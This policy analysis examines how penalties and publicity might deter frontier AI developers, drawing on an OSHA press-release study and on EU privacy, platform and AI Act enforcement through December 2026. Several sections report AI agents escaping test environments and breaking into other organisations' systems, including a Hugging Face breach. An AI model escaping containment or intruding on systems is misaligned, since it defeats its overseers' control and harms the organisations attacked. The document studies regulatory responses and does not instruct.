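The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In 2009, it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Each release described what the inspector had found and how much the employer had to pay.

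Johnson (2020, *Regulation by Shaming*) used OSHA's cutoff for press releases to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had little chance to keep their penalties just below it. Johnson examined later inspection results at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a press release reduced violations there by 73 percent. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

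The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations at workplaces near those that had crossed it. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, which is 73 percent of the average of 2.3.

This is a standard method, but it magnifies the uncertainty. Based on the standard error in Johnson's online appendix, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.9. The effect also shrinks with distance, to about 30 percent when the circle widens to 50 kilometres. The comparison with inspections is even less certain, since Johnson's 2017 draft gave the number as "at least 40". The study is good evidence that publicity helped, but its estimate of the size of the effect is much weaker.

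Employers also broke fewer of the rules that the press releases did not mention, and the effect was still visible two to three years later. But it appeared only in areas where unions were relatively strong, and the estimated effect was almost exactly zero where they were weak. Johnson's explanation is that employers feared workers would use the information to demand, for example, safer conditions or higher pay. Areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so the finding about unions is less secure than the comparison around the cutoff.

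OSHA publicised some fines but not others that were almost as large. Johnson compared workplaces near employers in these two groups, so his result shows the effect of adding publicity to a fine, not the effect of publicity alone.

In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled earlier research on deterring corporate crime and found that combining several measures had stronger and more consistent effects than using a single measure, such as a new law or a punishment. The review mixes very different offences and methods, and it can't show which combination would suit AI. Agencies that use several measures may also have more money and better staff, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the finding supports Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions.

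### Why five or six developers may react differently

The conditions that made these penalties work, or fail, are mostly absent in frontier AI.

| | Paper mills | Workplaces | Nurseries | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could learn from a penalty | About nine mills per regulator | Nearby workplaces in the same sector | Parents at the same nursery | Five or six companies |
| How often people break the rule | 423 times in nine years | About twice per inspection | Every week | Serious breaches should be rare |
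| How a breach comes to light | Monthly measurements | An inspector's visit | A teacher sees the parent arrive | Company reports, insiders or technical tests |
| What the rule requires | Emissions below a number | Detailed safety standards | Arrival by closing time | Often "adequate" or "reasonable" precautions |
| Penalty | $48,000 on average | At least $40,000, plus publicity | 10 shekels | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars |

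One fine may influence other developers even though there are few of them. The 217 mills answered to 23 authorities, so a typical mill had only about eight neighbours under the same regulator, and one fine still influenced them. But the total benefit of a fine depends on how many companies it influences. If a fine lowers every other company's chance of a breach this year from 20 percent to 8 percent, it prevents about 24 breaches among 200 plants but only 0.6 among six developers. The fine could still be worthwhile, because one breach by a developer might do far more harm than 24 by paper mills, but the regulator can't rely on the number of companies deterred to justify a fine in a weak case.

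A developer also knows its rivals well enough to attribute their fines to circumstances it does not share. By contrast, a mill manager who reads that the state has fined another mill has little reason to think that his own is safe. If an American attorney general sues an AI company that has quarrelled with the president, other developers may conclude that they need to stay on good terms with the White House, not that they need to run their tests. European developers might learn equally little from a European fine on an American company. The regulator can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and treating similar breaches alike, but with one case every few years, it will need a long time to show a consistent pattern.

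Competition can even reverse a penalty's effect on other firms. Few of a paper mill's customers will move to neighbouring mills when a state fines it, but if a regulator suspends one of five leading AI models, many of its users will move to the other four. The developers of those four then have more to gain from releasing their next models early.

In the earlier example, a 0.3 chance of a $1.7 billion fine was just enough to stop a developer from skipping its tests to gain $500 million. After the regulator suspends a rival, the developer thinks the chance has risen to 0.4, which raises the expected sanction to $680 million. But if the rival's customers are looking for a new supplier and this raises the gain to $700 million, the developer will now skip the tests. Fining the rival is less likely to have this effect because its model stays on sale. After suspending a model, a regulator should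 soon check the remaining developers.

A fine on one company deters others less if they can hide their breaches. The mills' monthly reports already revealed their violations, so a manager who expected tougher punishment had to expect it for every violation. A developer may be able to hide a skipped test. Suppose a fine on another company convinces the developer that the regulator punishes 80 percent of the breaches it discovers, instead of 40 percent. If the regulator discovers every breach, the expected chance of punishment rises from 40 to 80 percent. If it discovers one in five, the chance rises only from 8 to 16 percent. Reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers would therefore make each fine a stronger deterrent.

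Vague rules also weaken the lesson other firms can draw from a penalty. When a regulator fines a mill for exceeding a numerical limit, every other mill knows what to avoid. When a regulator fines a developer because its precautions were not "adequate", other developers need to know which precaution was missing and why it mattered. A series of detailed decisions can gradually make a vague duty clearer.

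Rare but severe harms are the hardest to judge from these studies, because researchers can only measure breaches that happen often enough to count. A regulator that prevented two thirds of late incident reports might still fail to prevent the one release that caused a disaster. The effect of a penalty may also fade. If an AI regulator punished one serious breach every three years, and the effect faded as it did among the mills and disappeared in the third year, breaches would be about 30 percent lower on average instead of 64 percent. For irreversible harms, this is a reason to rely more on orders before release than on the deterrent effect of past fines.

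### A body that can only publish

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) starting with publicity alone. They want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a model and who answers for letting it go ahead; who outside the company checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

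A small independent body would judge the answers. To pass, each answer would have to contain four things:

- the name of a person who owns the decision, rather than a committee or a job title
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will take effect
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

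The body would publish every answer with its own judgement and reasons, and keep a public list of who had not replied. A company would see the judgement before publication, and its response would appear alongside. The body would not inspect models, certify that they were safe or order anyone to do anything. In Bovens's terms, it could make developers explain themselves, but any consequences would have to come from someone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this limit and describe publication as a first step, followed by contracts that let an outside supervisor stop a model, and eventually by laws with licensing and sanctions.

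The proposed test of the body's independence is who can remove its members and who pays them. The five to seven members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No developer or investment fund that the body judged could have a seat. Participating developers and large investors would finance the body through a common fund, with none contributing more than 20 percent.

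The rules on removal are strong, since neither a company nor a minister could dismiss a critic. The funding is weaker, because the developers would pay voluntarily and could stop after a harsh judgement. The 20 percent limit means the body needs at least five contributors. If it had exactly five and one left, the other four could not replace the money without breaking the limit. The proposal requires two years of funding before the first judgement, which only delays the problem. A levy set by law would be safer.

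Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, to show that similar checks are common elsewhere. They call these illustrations rather than evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI, and they disclose that three of the researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way. Johnson's study is therefore the best evidence on whether publicity would change a developer's behaviour, and it is only partly encouraging.

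OSHA's press releases reported a government inspector's findings and a substantial fine, whereas the proposed body would report what a company had written about itself. The employers in Johnson's study had reason to fear that OSHA might inspect and fine them next, as well as the bad publicity, while a developer that ignored the new body would face only the publicity.

### When publicity would hurt a developer

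Publicity works as a sanction when the people it reaches can penalize the company. In Johnson's study, these were probably workers with strong unions. In AI, they could be engineers or customers. Engineers are scarce and can easily find another job, though some would lose valuable shares by leaving. Among customers, Rosenbacke and colleagues expect hospitals, banks and governments to prefer a developer with good answers, because these buyers must be able to defend decisions they make with its model. They concede that if buyers do not act on the judgements, the first developer to answer will take on the burden and gain nothing.

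The effect of a published bad judgement on a developer can depend on what large buyers have promised to do in response. Suppose answering an oversight body's questions properly would cost a developer $50 million in staff time and delayed releases. If a bad judgement would cost it 0.1 percent of its $20 billion turnover, or $20 million, it will ignore the questions. If governments buy $2 billion of its services each year and there is a 5 percent chance that a bad judgement would make them leave, the expected loss is $100 million, and the developer will answer.

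The finding also has to be easy to understand. The four requirements meet this test, because any journalist can see that a name or a date is missing. The public would be much harder to interest in a dispute over whether two containment tests were equivalent. Even a clear finding might get little attention, since the largest developers are in the news every day. The press releases in Johnson's study appeared to have two to three times as much effect in areas with smaller local newspapers, which were more likely to print the story.

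The body could do little about a complete but misleading answer. Northgate could name its head of safety, give a date, report that six decisions had changed after a challenge, and describe a successful test of its power to stop a release. All of this could be true even if nobody had the power to stop an agent during internal testing, the gap that let Northgate's own agent escape. The body could ask about this gap if it noticed it, but could not demand the logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves expect many answers to be fluent, plausible and impossible to check.

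Publicity would also do little if every developer failed in the same way, because customers would have no better supplier to switch to. This is more likely in a market with five suppliers than in one with hundreds. Some bad publicity could even help a developer, since a report that a model is too dangerous to control might convince investors that it is unusually capable. In an emergency, publicity is too slow, and describing a weakness before the developer has fixed it could help an attacker.

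A regulator with legal powers could use the same four requirements more effectively by making the answers compulsory, checking them against the company's records, and fining the company for lying. It could then publish the result so that customers and staff also put pressure on the company. This would be closer to what OSHA did and to the combinations that Schell-Busey and colleagues favoured.

The voluntary body could still be useful while legislatures are writing the law, but it runs the same risk as the nurseries. If it names a developer that refused to answer and nothing happens, other developers will learn that they can refuse too. Governments could lower that risk by announcing, before the body publishes its first judgement, that they will not sign new contracts with developers whose answers it judges inadequate.

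## Enforcement records: privacy, platform and AI rules in practice

European regulators have enforced the EU's current privacy law since 2018 and its law on large online platforms since 2023. Both laws allow higher fines than the 3 percent of turnover that a model developer risks under the AI Act, and both apply to some of the same companies. By early December 2026 the AI Office had been enforcing the AI Act for only four months, so the enforcement records under these two laws are the best guide to how often a European regulator uses strong powers, how long its cases take and how much money it collects.

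### Privacy fines that companies have not paid

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a multinational company's main regulator is usually the one in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and many others, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Between 2020 and 2025, it imposed just over €4 billion in fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Irish press reports in early 2026 put the amount collected at about €20 million, or half a percent of the total. A €17 million fine on Meta from 2022 probably accounts for most of the money collected.

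Irish procedure explains most of the gap. A company has 28 days to appeal, and if it does, it pays nothing until the case ends. Even without an appeal, the regulator has to ask a court to confirm the fine before it can collect. The companies appealed most of the large fines.

One case against WhatsApp shows how long enforcement can take. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry in December 2018 and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other European regulators thought this too low, and their joint board made Ireland reconsider, so the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. WhatsApp then sued the board as well, and the EU courts took until February 2026 to decide that it had the right to do so. The General Court still had to consider WhatsApp's actual complaint, more than seven years after the inquiry began.

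Most of the €4 billion is still in dispute rather than cancelled by judges, and Ireland may eventually collect much of it. But if a company pays a fine seven years late without interest, the fine costs it only about half the original amount, assuming the 10 percent annual return used earlier.

The AI Office should do better on this point, because a company that appeals a European Commission fine normally has to pay it or provide a bank guarantee during the appeal. The Irish figures are a more useful warning to governments designing a new national regulator, because a rule about when fines are due can remove most of the deterrent effect of the maximum fine.

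### Three platform fines since 2023

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to identify and limit risks to their users. The Commission directly enforces both the DSA and the AI Act's rules on models, so its DSA record is a closer comparison than Ireland's. According to the German news site inSüdthüringen, by December 2026 the Commission had opened over a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach. It had fined three companies: the social network X (€120 million) and the Chinese online retailers Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

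The X case took two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, and X has challenged the fine in court. The Temu case took about 19 months and ended with a fine on 28 May 2026 (Eunews, 2026). Other cases have moved more slowly. *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (The Brussels Times) reports that the Commission opened proceedings over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026, 31 months later. Meta can still respond before any decision. The Commission pointed to evidence that the risk to users had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual risk reports, so the delay has left users exposed to that risk for longer.

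If the AI Office opened formal proceedings against a developer in January 2027 and moved as quickly as the Commission did with Temu, the developer would be fined in August 2028. At the pace of the scam case, the developer would receive preliminary findings in August 2029, by which time it would probably have replaced the model several times.

Critics accuse the Commission of being too hesitant. It replies that its decisions need careful proof to survive in court, and that it aims to improve the platforms, not to fine them on principle. The first part of the reply is strong, since the Commission lost its original Intel fine because of gaps in its analysis. The second part is harder to judge. The Commission recently closed a different case against Meta after the company promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content. Users may get that improvement years earlier than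 a fine would have produced it. But a platform can also infer from three fines in more than three and a half years that it can wait for the Commission's objections and then negotiate.

The fines have also been far below the legal maximum of 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Temu's parent company, PDD, turned over roughly €50 billion in 2024. If the Commission could have counted all of it, the maximum was about €3 billion, and the fine was about one fifteenth of that. The fines may have been proportionate to the breaches, but an AI developer looking at these cases will not expect to pay close to 3 percent of its turnover for a first offence.

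The Commission has escalated quickly at the lower end of the pyramid. In March 2024, it asked Microsoft about the risks of Bing's generative AI features and got no response. Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context* reports that in May the Commission followed up with a legally binding request, with a ten-day deadline and the threat of sanctions.

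### The Google fine and the threat from Washington

In July 2026, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office gained its power to fine model developers within days of this threat, and most of the largest developers are American.

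American pressure has also reached individuals. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department announced that it would deny a visa to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA's creation. An official who signs an AI Act fine may therefore have personal as well as political reasons to hesitate.

Trump had threatened trade measures over an earlier fine in 2025, so the Commission knew how he was likely to react to the Google fine, and it went ahead anyway. This is reasonable evidence that American threats do not stop the Commission from acting. The fine may also have worked, since etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that by mid-September Google had changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services.

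The fine is weaker evidence of how far the Commission will go. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in about €890 million a day, and the law allows fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover. The breach may not have warranted a larger fine, or the Commission may have chosen an amount it thought Washington would tolerate. Outsiders cannot tell which, and they never see the cases that commissioners decide not to bring.

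The threat raises the expected cost of a fine even if Trump seldom carries it out. Suppose the Commission is considering a €500 million fine on an American AI developer and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the United States will respond with tariffs costing Europe €20 billion. The expected cost of the tariffs is €2 billion, four times the fine. The fine is still worthwhile if it prevents enough harm from later breaches, but commissioners will feel the cost of tariffs immediately, while few people will notice the harm that the fine prevents.

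### The first requests under the AI Act

Before August 2026, the EU depended on developers' goodwill, much as Britain's AISI does. In the spring, Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss the cyber risks of its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. ENISA eventually got to test leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but through a voluntary arrangement that took five months, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the arrangement.

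Two disclosures in July made the start of enforcement more urgent. OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic then announced that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July they were in talks with both companies.

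The AI Office's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August. By then it had set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on testing models. The 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting.

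The best available date for the office's first formal requests for information is 24 August, which Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model developers before the EU authorities, so he was well placed to know when the letters arrived. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The 29th was a Saturday, and the confusion probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions. The Commission confirmed the requests publicly but does not seem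 to have published the exact date.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which was misleading because a developer that ignored a request about a model would risk a fine. Regnier declined to name the recipients and told journalists that these were simple requests and that dialogue with all the companies continued, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

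### Training data and test environments

The requests covered copyright and safety. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received the copyright requests because they had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Regnier's figure of more than 30 seems to cover both subjects combined, so slightly fewer companies may have received questions about training data.

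In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no training data summaries, although the duty to do so had applied since August 2025. They assessed five summaries from other developers, and four passed. Small open-source teams had written some of the best ones, which makes it hard for a wealthy company to argue that the task is too difficult. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began, but this extension does not cover newer models.

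The AI Office asked the most advanced developers safety questions about security, outside evaluation of their models, and how they monitor models after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape from, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The escapes raised a legal problem because the AI Act does not apply to the research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. In September, MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were divided over whether this exemption protects a developer whose model breaks out of a test. The Commission held that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give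 companies enough legal certainty.

Both sides can find support in the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers is clearly operating in the real world. But the developer never meant to test it there. Under one of the Act's recitals, a developer's own model may count as being on the market when it is used internally, except for purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. The developer could argue that a safety test is such a process, and the Commission could answer that it stopped being one when the agent broke into someone else's systems.

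The Hugging Face case may be easier for the Commission than this dispute suggests. MLex describes the two models involved as unreleased, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have had continuing duties under the Act to reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, and the exemption would be much harder to invoke.

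Article 93 covers restriction, withdrawal and recall of models, so Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, was mistaken when he said that the AI Office could only impose fines, not restrict models. He also said, more plausibly, that a restriction may achieve little if people can still find the model online.

### More questions, but no formal case

The Commission's tone hardened in the autumn. In September, a spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, and the Commission announced that it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment. On 9 October, it convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on models that escape human control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

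Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, who relays the report but could not verify it independently, adds that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, so it sent formal requests. This appears to have been an investigation only in the everyday sense, because in November Virkkunen described opening investigations as a next step the Commission could still take.

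She also revealed that the AI Office had sent both companies further questions on Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The office was still analysing the companies' replies to its earlier requests. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

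By early December, no formal proceedings, corrective order or fine against a model developer had become public. The newest step under the AI Act was a ban, effective 2 December, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about apps of this kind. It sent those questions under the DSA, where its procedures are older and better tested.

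Virkkunen said in November that several American states were also investigating the escapes, but she did not name the states or the laws they were using. New York's frontier-AI law does not apply until January 2027. California's has applied since January 2026 and could be the basis for an investigation there. A state attorney general could also rely on older laws against hacking or unfair business practices, but an investigation under those laws would provide little evidence of whether the new ones work.

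### How many people do the work

In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. Other figures from that year count smaller groups and are easy to confuse. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the numbers Virkkunen gave in answer to a parliamentary question. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how developers manage risk, made its own estimate. The only estimate of how many staff are needed is from the think tank Pour Demain, as reported by Christoph.

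| Who gives the figure | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Commission official | Whole AI Office | 145 |
| Commission official | Regulation and compliance team | 34 |
| Commission official | AI safety team | 38 |
| Virkkunen | Staff working on AI safety | About 40 |
| Stan | Unit that evaluates models | 36 |
| SaferAI | People working on enforcement | About 35 |
| Pour Demain | Staff needed to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 | At least 160 |

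The compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, less than half of what Pour Demain recommends. The Commission has proposed another 38 for the AI Office. AP described this expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 joined these two teams, the total would be 110, which is 50 short of that recommendation. Some of the new staff will presumably have to supervise AI systems, a task that the Omnibus enlarged.

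Pour Demain's target is for 2030 and is one organisation's judgement, so the office is not necessarily failing today. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet concludes from the shortage that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Suppose a serious investigation needs eight people from the compliance team for two years. A team of 34 could run four such investigations at once, which would cover most of the leading developers but leave only two people to read the replies from the other companies.

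### How credible is an AI Office sanction?

A developer deciding whether to fear the AI Office needs to consider its authority, information, staff and willingness to enforce, and whether its decisions would hold up in court. The evidence is good on information and staff and partial on willingness, but there is very little on authority or on how its decisions would fare in court.

The office has the legal power to demand access to a model, order changes and impose fines, but it has not yet publicly used any of these powers. Developers did answer its first requests for information. Its authority over released models looks secure, at least on paper. Its authority over a model that escapes during testing depends on how the courts read the research exemption, which matters most in the incidents that prompted the November questions.

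Getting information about incidents is the office's clearest weakness. A regulator that learns of some incidents from newspapers has probably missed others, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI sent an email. If a developer thinks Brussels has only a 30 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident, even the $600 million fine in the earlier example would not deter it. The whistleblower channel and the Commission's own test environments could raise the chance of discovery, but neither has a public record of results yet.

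The office has enough staff to pursue a few developers if it chooses its cases carefully. It would struggle if several companies fought it at once, or if another series of incidents occurred during a case. The 2027 budget will show whether the member states and Parliament want to expand its capacity.

**Willingness.** The office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began and followed them with harder questions. But the European Commission had promised beforehand that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because dialogue would remain its first choice. There was no public case in the first four months, and Touzet thinks the first three to six months are likely to set the tone for years.

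It is too early to call this timidity. The Commission opened its first DSA case, against X, less than four months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. The AI Office is only slightly behind that pace, and its subject is harder. The Google fine shows that commissioners will punish a large American company despite threats from Washington. They may be more cautious with AI developers, because European businesses and governments increasingly want to use their models. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If a developer puts such a system on the market anyway, commissioners will have to decide whether to use Article 93.

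No EU court has ruled on a sanction under the AI Act's rules for models, and the procedural regulation has been in force only since August. The Commission's long experience with competition cases helps, but judges in those cases have checked its technical evidence thoroughly. Whether its AI Act sanctions survive in court will depend a great deal on which case comes first.

A missing summary of training data would be the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can check whether a developer has published one and no judge would have to decide whether a test was realistic. A prompt, substantial fine would show other developers that the office is willing to punish and able to win. A case about an escaped agent would take longer and could fail on the research exemption alone, but only such a case can establish whether the Act covers a dangerous model before its release.
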